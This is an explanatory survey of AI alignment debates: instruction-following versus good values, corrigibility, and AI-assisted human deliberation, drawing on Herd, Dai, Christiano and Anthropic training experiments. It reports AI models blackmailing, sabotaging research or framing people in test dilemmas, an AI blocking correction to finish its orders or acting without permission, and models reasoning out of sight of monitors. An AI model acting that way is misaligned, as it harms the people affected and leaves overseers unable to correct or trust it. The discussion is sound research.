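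Herd compared the AI to a good employee. Even if she is certain that her boss deeply wants a holiday, she doesn't clear his calendar for a month without asking. If he tells her to open a European division, she shows him the possible plans first, because each one closes off different opportunities.

Herd mainly argues that this target leaves room to correct mistakes. If the AI misunderstands an instruction, the user can give it another one, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values will try to keep pursuing them. People could also decide what they want for the far future as they go, with the AI's help. A commenter added a commercial reason to expect this outcome, since customers pay for AI that helps them and would not rent one that spent its time on whatever was best for humanity.

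Aiming for an instruction-following AI doesn't avoid Dai's objection. Herd conceded in a discussion that an AI could do exactly what people mean only if it understood their values perfectly. He answered that an instruction-following AI can work with an imperfect understanding, because it can ask questions and its user can explain. Shah reached a similar position, that an AI could use rough knowledge of people's ends to carry out narrower requests.

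By 2025 Herd thought instruction-following was more likely to be tried, but harder than he had first believed. In his follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he pointed out that the AI again has an incentive to block corrections, since a new order would stop it from completing its latest one. He proposed that the AI give top priority to shutting down when told to, then to staying open to future instructions, and only then to carrying out the latest one. He admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack.

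Herd also worried about unauthorised users and about mixing obedience with other training goals. Developers already train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An AI that can remember its conclusions about how to interpret conflicting goals may gradually change what it pursues. Herd still preferred instruction-following, as a step towards AI with good values.

One commenter thought developers would need AI with good values sooner, because as AI becomes more capable, people will find many more ways to ask for things that harm others, and no list of forbidden actions could cover them all. The AI itself would have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires it to understand human values and apply them well. Herd accepted that developers might mix the two approaches. The objection is strong because an AI that serves its user's means perfectly may still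 harm people who aren't giving it instructions.

Another commenter argued that defending the world against out-of-control AI would take drastic, norm-violating action. An obedient AI would take such action only if wise people ordered it to, while one with good values could act without permission. This commenter leaned towards giving AI good values but supported research on both approaches. Acting without permission would be disastrous if the AI's values were wrong, and people could not rely on a later instruction to stop it.

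Either target, obedience or good values, could also erode during training. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes a brain-like AI with two learning algorithms that run continually. One learns about the world and finds plans that fit the AI's current desires, and the other reshapes those desires. Byrnes warns that designers who try to prevent specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its training objective but defeats its purpose, are working against the learning algorithm, which may find a workaround they didn't foresee.

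### Evidence from training language models

Recent experiments bear on part of Dai's argument, whether a system behaves better in new situations when it has learned reasons as well as correct actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude and placed them in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

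The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples using extra instructions that led the AI to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of some 85 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The best of the extra instructions combined ethical reasoning and openness about uncertainty with leaving final decisions to humans, drawing on both sides of the debate about obedience and values.

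A dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well as the large one, even though its examples were quite unlike the tests. In them, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, and when the experimenters skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

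Kutasov and colleagues had less success with a method closer to Dai's price list. They selected training examples using scores from Anthropic's preference model, which rates answers according to learned preferences. Learning from preferences was one of Shah's examples of narrow value learning. The results were worse than the 15% from another filter. The researchers thought the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looked like in these dilemmas.

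The improvements may also depend on the kind of failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced these problems, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained on, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents worked on failures that already had public benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for resources that do not exist yet.

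In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* gave a more cautious account of Anthropic's experience. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was also concerned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading their reasoning.

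Neither the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* nor Lindsey's warning tests Dai's claim directly. Every version of Claude had already learned a great deal about human ends, including what resources are for, from its training text. The experiments also measured misconduct, not whether a model could value unfamiliar resources correctly. A direct test would give two systems the same factual knowledge but give only one of them information about a person's ends, then have both make trades for her after conditions had changed.

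## Is human deliberation safe to assist?

Christiano thought that narrow value learning could matter for the long-term future partly because an AI that knows little about a person's ends might still help her work them out. Dai objected that people may have bad preferences about how to think, and that an AI able to satisfy those preferences could do lasting harm.

### Christiano's argument from deliberation

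The argument starts from a person's preferences about how to think. An AI may be unable to infer what a woman wants for the year 3000, but it can learn that she likes to hear both sides of a question and doesn't want to count the same argument twice. When she makes such a mistake, she goes against her own short-term preferences, so the AI can point it out without understanding her deeper values. This helps her deliberate better, and her eventual conclusions can then define what is valuable, even in situations very different from any the AI has seen. Christiano allows the deliberation to be real or hypothetical, so an AI might also predict what she would conclude after years of thought.

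Suppose a man is deciding whether to leave his money to his children or to medical research. His assistant notices that he has counted three articles by one charity as three independent sources. He would want to know this whichever way he is leaning, and the assistant can tell him without taking a view on what he owes his children.

Dai pointed out that this depends on people having good preferences about deliberation. He asked whether human deliberation might be safe only because of the constraints people face. Someone who wants to change his mind today has to read, argue or wait, and he may reconsider along the way. With technology that could edit his beliefs directly, he might not have the chance to reconsider.

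### Two wishes that people could not carry out

Dai's first example is a person who wants to make himself 100% certain that God exists before he deliberates any further. He can't do it, so he keeps thinking, and eventually realises that complete certainty is a bad idea.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what he would have lost. Suppose he believes in God with probability 0.99 and then meets evidence that is 1,000 times likelier if God does not exist. His new probability is

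0.99 × 1 / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000) ≈ 0.09

If he had started at exactly 1, the second term in the denominator would be 0 × 1,000, and his probability would stay at 1 no matter how strong the evidence was. Likewise, an atheist who sets the probability to 0 would stay at 0.

This example challenges Christiano's premise that errors in deliberation go against the deliberator's own short-term preferences, because the man wants to make this error. An assistant that removes only the mistakes he would object to would leave it in place, and one that can edit beliefs might make the error for him. The assistant could then correct his memory and logic for centuries without ever getting him to reconsider.

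Dai later added an example "from our own community", a quotation about updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, even when it has since learned something that makes the action look bad. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin. On heads, she pays a player £10,000, but only if she has correctly predicted that he would pay her £100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, paying gains him nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = £4,950, so an updateless player pays.

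The quotation comes from *The Commitment Races problem*, which Kokotajlo published in August 2019. He describes how agents that care only about consequences can gain by committing before others do. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. This gives each driver a reason to commit before thinking properly, and if both commit at the same time, they crash. He writes that going updateless is like making a lot of commitments at once.

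Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He imagines how badly that would have gone if she could have made any commitment credible. He says that when he first learned about updatelessness, a few years earlier, he resolved to be updateless from then on. "I am now glad that I couldn't actually commit to anything then," he writes.

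His resolution came from thinking about decision theory, so it is harder to dismiss as a failure to think. It challenges Christiano's premise that removing errors from deliberation makes its results good enough to rely on. A person can reason well, reach a conclusion too early and want to make it permanent, and an AI that helped him reason faster would bring him to that point sooner.

The harm is less clear than in the God example. When a commenter asked Kokotajlo what would have happened if he had become updateless, he felt nervous about it but had no clear example of anything bad. In a later discussion, he thought every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led to "pretty disastrous" behaviour, but he said he wasn't sure.

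Dai's comment dates from 27 September 2019, eight months after Shah republished the essay. No reply to it appears in the thread.

### Keeping some constraints on purpose

An AI could deliberately preserve some of the old constraints, though nobody in the debate suggested this. It might refuse to help anyone make a belief certain or remove his ability to change his mind, which would block both of Dai's examples. But the man who wants certainty doesn't want this rule, so the AI could hardly have learned it from his short-term preferences. Its designers would have to supply the rule, and they would need some idea of which changes to a mind are dangerous. Many people welcome some changes that make later choices harder, such as marriage vows and treatments for addiction.

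Christiano has since suggested something similar. In a discussion with Dai about a later essay, he said he was most inclined towards "paternalistic" restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. Such restrictions would go beyond removing errors that people would recognise as errors, since they would stop people from doing some things they want to do.

Designers could also impose a delay before any irreversible change, so that someone who still wanted certainty after a year could have it. The right length is hard to choose, because the delay has to outlast the mistake, and Kokotajlo was looking back on a decision from several years before. A researcher in the SERI MATS training programme worked out a version for commitment races. Under it, commitments stay non-binding for a fixed period, and each participant then confirms or withdraws them in light of what others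 have decided. The researcher acknowledged that the delay would create new races. A delay also does little about gradual changes. Someone who talks to a persuasive AI every evening may become as certain as the man in Dai's example without ever asking for an irreversible procedure.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a partial fix for AI agents that commit too early. When such an agent learns of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its original probabilities to include that possibility and then reconsiders its commitment. This would help an agent that committed because it had overlooked something, but the man who made himself certain of God has already heard of atheism and given it a probability of zero.

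### Relying on human judgement

Dai called his objection an instance of a wider concern about "humans not being safe", especially when conditions change. He had argued in an earlier post that many AI safety problems probably have human counterparts. For example, people's judgement may fail in conditions unlike those that shaped it, just as an AI can fail on inputs unlike its training data. He thought AI designers shouldn't assume that people are safe and then try to prove that AI systems built around them are safe.

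One commenter on that post thought the danger came from reflection and that gut instincts were the check on it. For example, a man may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people, but feel instinctively that this is wrong. Dai replied that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Nobody has the experience to judge by instinct whether switching the game off would be wrong. Dai came to think that intuition and deliberate reasoning should check each other. If so, an AI that is very good at talking people out of their misgivings could weaken the check that intuition provides while appearing to help them reason.

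Shah was pessimistic about AI solving these problems for people. He found it hard to see how to build a safe AI without relying on humans in some way to determine what good behaviour is. Thousands of years of work on that question had produced little consensus, and he doubted that an AI could outdo all of it and be completely correct. He hoped instead to train the people who supervise AI systems not to have the problems Dai described.

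Dai replied that some ways of relying on people demand much less of their judgement than others. He suggested that an AI could take its ultimate goals from idealised humans, such as detailed simulations of people living in a safe and familiar virtual environment. The AI would learn from real people at first but could correct itself later if they became corrupted. Shah said he would often trust real people more, because some things have to be experienced. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding until he tried it himself. Dai pointed out that idealised people could choose to have such experiences once they were ready, and Shah withdrew this objection.

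Christiano thought Shah's hope was realistic for only part of the problem. Carefully trained supervisors could help produce an AI that tries to do what its user wants, but they couldn't replace the user. Someone who wanted to make himself certain of God could still ask for that, however sensible the supervisors were.

Another commenter proposed that an AI combine several moral theories and ask its human overseer whenever they conflict. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. The AI can rule out an action that is wrong under every theory without deciding which theory is true. If creating a billion happy people is good under one theory but there is no reason to do it under another, the AI can recognise that it shouldn't decide alone, whereas an AI with only the first theory might go ahead without asking.

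But the proposal only gives an AI a rule for when to consult the overseer, and doesn't improve the overseer's judgement. The theories are most likely to disagree about the strange cases for which nobody's judgement has been tested. An overseer who had already made himself certain of some doctrine would settle every disagreement in its favour. And if all the theories share a mistake, the AI won't ask at all.

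### Christiano's replies elsewhere

Christiano discussed the underlying problem with Dai on other occasions. In one exchange, Dai said he could see two ways to become confident that an AI's help with deliberation was safe. Researchers could work out what good reasoning is, define it formally and show why the definition is right, or they could show that the AI leads to much the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating in an ideally safe and supportive environment. Dai doubted that anyone could do either in time.

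Christiano thought a lower standard would do. An aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they carry out "whatever reflective process they prefer", but it doesn't need to share the preferences they would have after reflection. He hoped to show how deliberation could become smarter without introducing harmful optimisation, by which he meant a process within it that pursues the wrong goal. As a comparison, he said he would happily use a toaster if he had watched a less capable engineer build it and checked that it made toast, even without a philosophical account of how the engineer's mind worked. He would treat a relativity textbook the same way.

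Dai agreed about toasters and textbooks, because people have plenty of evidence that these don't permanently derail anyone's thinking. He wanted much stronger assurances for AI. A few subtle mistakes in a textbook do little damage when nobody can exploit them, but in a world with several superintelligent systems, some of those systems might be able to exploit such mistakes.

Christiano's lower standard may be enough for people who want to keep their options open. But it doesn't resolve Dai's God example, in which the process the man prefers begins with making himself certain.

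A better answer comes from the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*, from the same month as Dai's objection. When Dai pressed him there on the term "short-term preferences", Christiano explained that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection. He also said he saw narrow value learning as a step in training a larger system, not as the whole AI. On this reading, the AI would refuse to make the man certain, because the man would reject the idea if he thought it through.

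The AI would then have to know what kind of thinking counts. In Dai's example, the man rejects certainty only because he was unable to adopt it first. If the AI predicts what he would conclude if he were free to edit his own beliefs, the predicted man may make himself certain and never reconsider. In that discussion, Dai also said that an AI that learns the wrong way to reflect on a person's behalf could wrongly conclude that, on reflection, she doesn't want to be able to correct it. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that getting this wrong was probably the main way to fail. He also allowed that there might be no process of reflection that captures what a person wants.

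### Deliberation without competition

In his later essay, Christiano wrote that making AI do what its users intend is one step towards separating deliberation from competition. Competition pushes people to become whatever wins, and to adopt the ideas that spread most easily. He proposed that people let AI systems earn money for them and protect them, giving people time to decide what they want. If the AI systems are good enough at this, the outcome of the competition should have little effect on what people conclude.

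Persuasion makes this separation difficult. People need to talk to each other in order to deliberate, but rivals can use the same conversations to manipulate them. Christiano had noted in 2019 that an AI that defines its goals as whatever its user wants is also vulnerable, because an attacker only needs to change what the user wants. He didn't expect the separation to be complete.

Dai extended his constraint objection to whole societies. He wondered whether deliberation had progressed this far only because of competition. Modern standards of evidence and argument came largely from the European Enlightenment, and he thought they spread mostly through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or keep up. Without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano accepted that competition works as a sanity check and that removing it is scary.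 But he saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread, and thought careful deliberators would build in their own safeguards.

Dai also guessed that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought most of the first 10% would come from people locking in a poor view before they could reconsider, as in Dai's examples. Neither derived these figures from data. Even so, Christiano considered the problem about as important as AI alignment, though it received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

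### Dai's position in 2025 and 2026

Dai has become more worried about how good AI's help will be. He has warned for several years that AI may be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at other subjects, because training needs either a lot of data or quick, easy feedback, and these fields offer little of either. He now fears that AI could even slow philosophy down by producing persuasive arguments faster than it makes real progress. He points to reports of chatbots that flatter their users or encourage their delusions.

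Dai describes philosophical argument as a tree of claims, objections and replies to objections. If every argument has three replies, the tenth round of replies contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, arguments. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree already disagree about what follows from it. AI can add branches, but people may be unable to read them all, and an AI with poor judgement may explore the wrong ones. Dai therefore thinks the transition to advanced AI would be enormously risky unless people either understand how philosophy makes progress or build AI that can reach correct philosophical conclusions by itself. He says this holds even if people have corrigible AI to help them, which contradicts the hope behind Christiano's argument.

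Dai also thinks AI developers employ too few philosophers. He compares this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists, and adds that ethics, unlike physics, has no settled results for engineers to apply. He admits that professional oversight has worked badly in bioethics, where it led to bans on trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

In a 2025 discussion, another participant doubted that more philosophy would help. He argued that intellectuals have often been the quickest to commit themselves to a detailed system of values, while rules of thumb such as protecting free speech and preventing any group from locking in its power have a better record. Dai answered that careful philosophy differs from the loose reasoning usually called philosophy, and that many people's moral views follow contests for status instead. Dai's updatelessness example partly supports the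 critic, since Kokotajlo got the idea from decision theory. Kokotajlo says he is now more sceptical even of commitments that seem good, and would rather keep the ones that served his ancestors well.

Dai would prefer to pause AI development now and use the time to work on these problems, and he thinks an early pause would make later pauses easier. He recently noticed a consideration against pausing, which is that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results.
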